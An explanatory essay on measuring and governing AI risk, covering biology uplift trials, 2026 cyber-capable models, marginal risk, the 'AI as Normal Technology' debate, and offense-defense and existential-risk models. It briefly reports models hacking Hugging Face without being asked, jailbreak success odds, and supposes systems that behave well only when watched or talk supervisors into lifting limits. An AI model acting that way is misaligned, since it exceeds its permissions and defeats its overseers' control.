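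AI helped novices far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or about 3.4 times. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On one test that asked for long written answers, novices with and without AI scored about the same.

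Earlier trials that used written tasks found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet. It also describes an exercise by the research institute RAND that found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. RAND's participants used ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to answer. The tasks and participants differed too much between these studies to show a trend, though the newer models seem to help more.

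### Trained users and newer models

A trained biologist can spot a bad answer, ask a better follow-up question and carry out the advice by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why AI has sped up trained researchers in other studies but did little for the participants in theirs. A beginner who gets stuck at an early step also never finds out whether the model could have helped with a later one.

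In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the 50 participants with doctorates gained an average of 0.88 points in accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the 50 students gained 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference, although graders judged none of the plans fully viable. These participants only wrote plans, so the results don't show what AI adds to a trained person's work in the laboratory.

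Far fewer people have such training, but they begin much closer to success. Suppose a million beginners each have a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster, and 10,000 trained people each have a one in 100,000 chance. The expected number of disasters is 0.1 from each group, so doubling either group's chances adds the same danger. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes Anthropic's disclosure that several scientists and state-backed research groups had used its models for potentially dangerous biological research. The disclosure suggests that a threat model that considers only beginners is incomplete, though it doesn't show how many of these users meant harm, since a good deal of legitimate science is also potentially dangerous.

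The trial is also weak evidence about models released since. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. One task included a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as passing it. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 completed the task. The success rate at the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), rather than 21 percent (12 of 56) as the original count implied.

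Bad advice from the models was partly to blame for the beginners' failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. This weakens the reassuring explanation that beginners failed because they lacked the feel for laboratory work that only practice gives. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally that people who work on biosecurity rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Still, the 29 people who had a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest, so the others might have done worse than 41 percent even with good advice. It would also take a new trial to show whether the newer models' better answers help beginners succeed.

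New trials are slow to produce results. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, when the models the participants had used were out of date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such a trial every six months and developing trial designs for experts as well. It adds that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

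### What Anthropic and OpenAI concluded in late 2026

Developers cannot wait for a trial of every model, so they combine smaller tests with judgment. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of biological and chemical danger, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a CB-2 model could do the same for novel weapons, which normally require scarce expertise. By mid-2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as CB-1 but not CB-2.

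Anthropic has had limited confidence in its judgments about the second level. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 described this judgment as much less clear than for earlier models, and concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on September 1, again with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found that model only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses limiting its ability to replace experts.

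Anthropic had teams of experts work on practice scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November (results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants across two scenarios, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model rated its ideas as newer than they were. Producing an unworkable plan in two days instead of 15 does not make someone much more dangerous.

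Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. The complaint is fair because a developer that sets no threshold in advance can explain away each higher score, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to do so.

OpenAI has started to test models on parts of research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two such tests. In one, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The other measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. These tests are closer to expert work than exam questions are, but 21 results are a small sample, and the simulation doesn't involve handling real specimens.

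### Marginal risk

People could do harm with search engines, textbooks and older software before any of these models existed. The marginal risk of a model is the harm it adds to what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm with existing tools

Active Site compared AI users with a group that could use only the internet. If it had compared them with people who had no information at all, it would have credited the models with everything people could learn from a video.

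How much harm a new model adds depends heavily on whether earlier models count as existing tools. Suppose each new model raises expected harm by 10 percent over the one before it. No single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases expected harm is about 6.7 times its starting level. A developer that compares each model only with the last one could approve all 20. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would reveal the increase.

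A fixed baseline, by contrast, can overstate how much harm a single release would add. If attackers can already download an equally capable open-weight model, withholding another one prevents little harm, however dangerous both are compared with a search engine. The fixed baseline is useful for measuring how much danger AI has added in total, but the danger added by a particular decision is better measured against the current one.

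In computer security, an estimate of marginal risk should also subtract the harm a model prevents, because the same skill that helps a thief find flaws to exploit helps a company find and repair them. Marginal risk could even be negative if defenders get the model early enough and act on what it finds, which was part of the reasoning behind the restricted releases of 2026.

### Computer security from April to December 2026

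Testers have to infer less about a model's capacity for harm in computer security than in biology. A model that breaks into a copy of a real program has done much of what an attacker would do, and the attack requires no lab work such as culturing cells.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic later said it had shown at launch that the model could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software on its own. Only about two months later, in June, the public got comparable ability when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with safeguards. It released the same underlying model to a restricted group as Mythos 5. The delay gave defenders time to repair flaws, but once Fable 5 was released, public safety depended on how well its safeguards worked.

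In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this, because the world was already replacing its cryptographic standards.

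In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned in a letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The letter followed several breaches, including one in July in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High" for cyber capability. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra, and on September 1 it concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected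 targets given only a general goal. Critical models require stronger safeguards during development and before release.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running the browser. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. These results on real software are serious, but they are only a few examples, and OpenAI's definition refers to many critical systems, so readers have to trust the company's broader judgment. The published benchmark scores came from a version with special access to cybersecurity functions, which ordinary customers did not get.

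Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release. The company initially limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the estimate shows why OpenAI also monitors conversations and restricts suspicious accounts.

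No publicly known catastrophe had resulted from Mythos Preview or Astra by early December. This is weak evidence about how much harm the models could do, because both companies had restricted the most dangerous uses. It also doesn't rule out smaller crimes that nobody has traced to a model. The tests did some good, since OpenAI was reporting two newly found flaws to the software's maintainers.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They said they had told the US government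 promptly, were withholding their methods, and would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that cryptography was not about to collapse. OpenAI and Anthropic reported no attack that used the findings. The cost so far is mainly that of a hurried migration. Outsiders cannot tell how severe the weaknesses are while the details stay secret, but the secrecy is reasonable because publishing the details could help attackers before the migration is complete.

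A weakness in the mathematics behind a cryptographic method can affect far more systems than an ordinary software flaw. A company can fix a faulty program with an update, but a mathematical weakness requires everyone who relies on the method to switch to another. If the weakness lets someone decrypt messages, switching won't protect those an eavesdropper has already copied.

### Whether danger rises smoothly or in steps

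Most of the measured abilities have risen gradually, but the chance of completing a long attack can rise much more abruptly. If an attack needs n steps, all of them must succeed, and each has the same independent chance p of success, then:

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

If the attack takes ten steps and each has a 60 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, that rises to about 11 percent, and at 95 percent, to about 60 percent. Moderate improvements at each step therefore make little visible difference at first and a large one later. Something like this may have happened in the Active Site trial, where the AI group was ahead at nearly every step but did not complete the core tasks more often.

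Real attackers can retry a failed step, which makes the jump less sharp, and defenders may respond before the final step. The forecasters who expected a fivefold uplift to only double the likelihood of an outbreak evidently thought that obstacles outside the laboratory would offset much of the gain.

The potential harm from an attack can rise sharply when the attack no longer depends on scarce, skilled people. Ten skilled intruders who each need a month per target can attack 120 targets a year. If a model can do the same work without guidance, the number of targets depends on how many copies the attackers can afford to run, and a thousand copies working at the same speed could attack 12,000 a year. The words "without human intervention" are important in OpenAI's definition for this reason. A model that meets that condition may be only slightly better than its predecessor, which needed a person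 to correct it once a day.

Labels such as High and Critical, or CB-1 and CB-2, mark points on scores that may be rising smoothly, so they do not show that the danger itself comes in steps. Mowshowitz worries that the danger could still jump while scores rise gradually, if someone discovers how to work around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he doubts that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance. In its discussion of misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

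### Narrow systems

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* objects to the focus on artificial general intelligence. For an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon, a model with strong biological abilities would be enough, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Since AI has so far improved unevenly, Transformer expects the first society-wide dangers to come from models like this.

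A small specialized model could be dangerous yet fall below a threshold based on general intelligence or the computing power used in training, which counts against using either to measure danger. This is compatible with the view that concern should follow capability, as long as evaluators measure the capability that matters for the harm in question.

General ability adds to the danger of narrow tools, because most specialized programs need a skilled user and a general assistant can supply some of that skill. It may also be able to rebuild a tool whose developer has kept it private. The British government's AI Security Institute tested this in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). If coding agents can re-create a biological tool from limited public information, restricting access to the original will protect people less.

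### Whether tests exaggerate real attacks

A sceptic could accept all of these scores and still doubt that they predict much, because evaluators usually pick the target, supply the tools and let the model work without a security team trying to stop it. Real criminals have to choose a victim, avoid detection and turn a break-in into money or damage. In biology, strong scores on questions were accompanied by a success rate of about five percent in the lab.

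The objection is convincing for biology, where people have to turn advice into physical work, though it weakens as models' advice improves. It is less convincing for computer security. Astra's flaws were in real software, and the experts had not planted them. In the Hugging Face breach, models got into another company's systems without being asked. Tests can also understate the danger, because an evaluator has a few weeks and a limited budget, while a government's hackers can spend years building tools around a model.

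A working attack on one browser is still far from causing a blackout or a bank failure. To estimate how far, evaluators would need to know how quickly defenders fix the flaws that models find, how often attackers get past the safeguards, and how many victims suffer losses as a result. None of the model tests measures these things. GovAI advises companies to develop their safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

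## The argument that harm arises through adoption

Some researchers think that how much harm AI does depends largely on how users, defenders and institutions respond to new models. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so it could still have enormous effects. They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely.

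In September 2025 they restated the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that a long chain of events separates a gain in capability from its effect on society. Risks become real when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it, so users, companies and governments can intervene at many points. If this is right, how fast models improve matters less than what people do with them.

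### From methods to adaptation

Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early adopters learn to use them, and organizations and laws eventually adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and the obstacles that slow it.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Obstacles |
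|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Unreliability, and the work of fitting a product to real tasks |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

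For the first stage, the essay cites a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely much on this limit. They think the effects on society would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Turning a method into a reliable product can take much longer than developing the method. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone.

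People then have to learn how to use the product. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Organizations adapt even more slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electric motors had little measurable effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after redesigning whole factories around the production line.

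Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have the worst consequences. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. This is good evidence that advanced methods spread slowly in such fields, but it offers little reassurance about harm, because simple programs were already being used to make important decisions about people's lives.

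### Capability and power

The essay also separates capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system with no access to anything has little power. On this account, AI escapes human control when growing capability gives a system power and the system then uses that power against people's interests.

Those who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, or giving systems aims that suit their developers and users. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting access. They borrow methods from older kinds of engineering, such as giving a program only the permissions its task requires, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. For instance, a company could let an AI system prepare payments but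 have a separate program block any transfer above a fixed sum.

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution would catch most misaligned systems early. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before they let it run a factory. This argument is persuasive for systems that fail openly, but ordinary caution would not catch a system that behaves well only while people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also helps people detect it. Neither side can yet show whether detection will keep up with deception.

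Their confidence also depends on the prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, limits on access will be much less secure, because a system could talk its supervisors into lifting them.

For misuse, the essay places the main defenses outside the model. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the writer wants to advertise shoes or steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people even if the model writes the scam email. The argument is somewhat too strong for models that run on a developer's own servers, because the developer can look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests. It applies fully to open-weight models, which anyone can run in private.

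Harm during a developer's own testing is a more direct exception to the claim that risks arise at deployment.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should invest mainly in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They also want to protect the free press and fair labor markets, which they count among the foundations of democracy.

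They reject nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. Knowledge of how to build models has already spread widely, and enforcement would become more intrusive as training became cheaper. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all their users at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a risk in favoring more competition and open releases of models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But an open release cannot be reversed, so a change of course could affect only later models.

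In 2026 they defended resilience again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. They argue that automated tools for finding software flaws had outperformed unaided people for years and were free for anyone to download, but that defenders used these tools more effectively than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. They concede that the early internet was much less secure, and that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

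Resilience also requires better defenses across many institutions, including schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little to provide these defenses, which they blame on slow lawmaking and poor coordination between agencies. This weakens their case in practice, because the defenses can't protect anyone unless someone funds them.

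### How fast adoption has been

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months in meetings before it buys a tool to predict sepsis, but its doctors can consult a chatbot without asking anyone.

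The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week.

AI as Normal Technology replies that such figures mix trivial tasks with serious ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Availability is also a poor guide to use. Almost a year after ChatGPT introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

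Both sides are probably right about different stages. Individuals have taken up AI very quickly, while reorganizing a hospital around it takes much longer. But hours of use are a poor measure of danger. The AI Futures Project gives the example of the April 2025 US tariffs, whose odd formula resembled the ones four popular chatbots suggested when people asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI. If an official had used it, one short session would have affected trade with most of the world but added almost nothing to the hours Americans spent using AI.

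### Whether capable systems speed up their own adoption

More capable systems may also be easier to adopt. The prediction tools of the 2010s needed specialists to install and explain them, whereas a general assistant takes instructions in plain language. AI companies face few of the usual obstacles to adoption, since they are skilled users and lightly regulated. The AI Futures Project expects them to use their models to speed up research, and eventually to use superintelligent systems to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars, arguing that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades of work on the cars may only show how inefficiently earlier AI learned from experience.

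Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles to adoption lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of delaying its replacement are obvious.

Suppose a method takes two years to invent, its first products take three, early adopters need five to learn to use them, and organizations and laws need 20 to adapt, for a total of 30 years. If AI made everything except the last stage ten times as fast, the total would still be 21 years. If it also halved the last stage, the total would fall to 11. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI can speed up changes in organizations and laws. A long clinical trial takes time whoever designs it, but good advice could quickly clear up a manager's confusion about how to use a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor admit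 in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

### Harms that need only one user

Slow adoption gives no protection against a harm that one person can cause. If a million people have access to a model and one of them wants to use it for mass murder, it hardly matters how much the others use it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, writing that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares.

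The claim that risks arise at deployment therefore covers two different kinds of harm. Mass unemployment requires adoption across an economy, which gives governments years to notice and respond. A biological attack requires only that a would-be attacker has access to the system, which can happen on the day of release. The four stages are a good guide to harms like unemployment but a poor guide to harms like a biological attack.

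### How harm changes while capability stays the same

The harm a model does can rise or fall after release even if its capability stays fixed, because more people get access to it, using it becomes cheaper, and defenders learn what to expect. Suppose ten criminals can use an attack method and each has a 20 percent chance of success, so two attacks succeed on average. A year later, a thousand criminals have the same method, but better defenses have cut the chance to 1 percent. On average, ten attacks now succeed, though only one would if defenders had cut the chance to 0.1 percent.

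In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases a strategy on two cost trends. She observes that the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls rapidly. A capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Nuclear nonproliferation would face the same problem if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

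Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this period, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might help power companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and evaluators can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities.

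A buffer is useful only if it lasts long enough to put the defense in place. If hospitals need 24 months to replace vulnerable equipment and the buffer lasts six, they remain exposed for 18 months.

The buffer now appears short. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available models trailed the leading ones by a few months at most, and that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. These are rough estimates of general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Toner's estimate of a couple of years and their estimate of a few months can both be correct, because running a model on rented servers is easier than shrinking it to fit a laptop. The shorter period matters more for an organized criminal group that can afford to rent servers.

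Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the short gap is a reason to invest in resilience, because restrictions would give so little extra time. The gap is also a reason for concern about capability, since defenders with only a few months need warning before a model appears. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

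Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against a loss of control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

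### Attack and defense

When a technology spreads to both sides, it can favor attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. They use contest success functions, which give each side's chance of winning based on how much both sides invest. In both models, growing investment favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

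With small armies, a defender can't guard an entire border, so an attacker can look for the gap. With very large ones, the defender can have troops everywhere. A simplified version of the software case makes the pattern easy to calculate. Suppose a program has N flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses:

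usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10 percent of them, the attacker has about nine that the defender has missed. If each side finds half, the attacker has 25. At 90 percent the number falls back to nine, and at 99 percent it is about one. AI that makes both sides better at searching code would therefore increase the danger until each side finds half the flaws, and reduce it after that.

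The result depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If they repair only half of them, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises to 50 as both sides get close to finding every flaw, and defense never gains the advantage. Old hospital equipment that nobody updates may be in this position. The simple version also assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that both sides have equally good tools. A criminal group that gets a strong model before the software's maintainers do could be ahead for a while at any level of capability.

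Counting flaws can also mislead when an attacker needs only one. Even if both sides find 99 percent of the 100 flaws, there is about a 63 percent chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed. That chance falls below 10 percent only when each side finds about 99.9 percent. Defenders may need to be extremely thorough before the advantage helps them much.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* describes a race between two sides but leaves out the peacetime cost of their rivalry. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* includes it in a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states fare best when defense has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and deterrence is cheap. They fare worst when the attacker's advantage is intermediate, because they need large armies to keep the peace and fight large wars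 when peace fails. A large attacker's advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be quicker and less costly. This pattern probably doesn't apply to terrorists, whom a state can't deter by building up an army.

### Technology, wealth and the risk of extinction

Another formal model asks whether technological progress makes civilization less likely to survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, measure danger by a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that people cause their own extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss:

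δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ is the hazard rate, and δ̄ is a constant that scales it. A is the level of technology and also the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or banning profitable but risky activities. The exponent α determines how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β determines how strongly reducing x lowers it.

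Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society consumes everything it can, the hazard doubles. If society keeps consumption constant, x falls to one half and the hazard halves. If society instead lets x fall to about 0.71, the hazard stays constant and consumption still rises by 41 percent.

The danger rises at first because a poor society values extra consumption highly and has a less valuable future to protect. In the model, the best policy at this stage is to spend nothing on safety. As people grow richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives and survival becomes worth more. Eventually, giving up consumption for safety becomes worthwhile, and the danger starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the rise and fall that some economists expect in pollution as countries get richer.

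In the model, civilization's survival depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When γ is 1.5, a dollar is worth only an eighth as much to someone who consumes four times as much. Civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise the annual risk to its survival doesn't fall fast enough. Even a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year would leave a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

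Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year now and begins to fall roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would skip ten dangerous years. They chose some of the values to make the graph clear, so these numbers are not forecasts.

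Besides γ > 1, the result needs β to exceed α, which means that society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all its new productive capacity on protection. The result also assumes that a planner makes the best choice for everyone at every moment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that without such a planner, faster progress can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero if safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of technological progress. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier draft, objected that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Such rivalry is realistic, and greater wealth alone would not end it.

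The form of the hazard is also uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses two more conservative versions, one in which danger rises with the logarithm of consumption and one in which it has a fixed ceiling, and both still support strong warnings. Danger might also come mainly from introducing new technologies, in which case faster progress could increase or reduce it. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

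The model gives little support for speeding up AI in particular, because A stands for technology as a whole and the benefit of acceleration depends on everything advancing together, including vaccines and other protections. The model is relevant here mainly because it implies that the same level of technology can be more or less dangerous depending on how much people give up for safety.

### Slow accumulation

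Harm can also build up from the wide use of moderately capable systems, even if no single event looks like a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative existential risk and contrasts it with the decisive kind, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable system. For instance, fraud and false information might gradually weaken trust in banks and governments until they collapse after a cyberattack that a healthy society would survive.

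Damage to institutions accumulates when AI causes it faster than society repairs it. If AI does 12 units of damage each year and society repairs 10, 20 units remain after ten years, though no single year stands out. If society could repair 13 units a year, no damage would accumulate. Whether wide use of moderately capable systems becomes dangerous depends on how fast institutions recover, and there is very little evidence about this.

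*The Economics of p(doom)* treats danger that grows with consumption as a case of accumulative risk. It adds that if an advanced AI system's values became fixed before anyone realized that consumption was raising the danger, the system might underestimate the risk, and perhaps nobody would act to reduce it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how adopting AI could cause harm even without an attacker or a system that seeks power. Governments depend on people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies depend on them as workers and customers, which gives both a reason to look after human interests. If AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. Each replacement may be sensible for the company or agency that makes it, and those that refuse may lose out to competitors. Companies that no longer need many workers could then use their wealth to influence laws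 and culture, making the change harder to reverse.

This argument relies on adoption, but it also requires considerable capability. AI would have to compete with people in most of the work that gives people influence, which moderately capable systems can't do. Kasirzadeh's version can begin with much weaker systems, though it is harder to see how it would lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

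Narayanan and Kapoor consider gradual social harm more important than a sudden AI takeover, but think such gradual harm is unlikely to be existential. They worry that companies will use AI to increase inequality and concentrate power, as businesses have done with earlier technologies. They expect people to keep important roles, because automated work becomes cheap and human effort moves to whatever machines can't yet do. They think more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

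Their own account of oversight complicates this prediction. They warn that if a person must approve every decision, the approval tends to become a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins. They propose audits and automatic monitoring instead. These could preserve control with far fewer people, but the rest of the population still wouldn't have the bargaining power that comes from their labor being needed.

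A slow process does leave time for elections, lawsuits and new regulations. The Industrial Revolution brought terrible working conditions, which later reforms greatly improved. Workers helped to win those reforms by going on strike, and the strikes worked because factories couldn't run without workers.

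## How weak or unreliable systems cause severe harm

A program with very little ability can do severe harm if an institution acts on its output and nobody catches the mistakes. Official inquiries have documented this for a Dutch program that scored applications for childcare benefits, an Australian program that calculated welfare debts, and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Only the Dutch program learned from data. The other two were ordinary automation, so they are not evidence of how often modern AI fails.

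### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays first and checks later, so a family that makes a mistake on its application can end up owing a large sum. From 2013, the tax authority used a program to pick out applications for its staff to check by hand.

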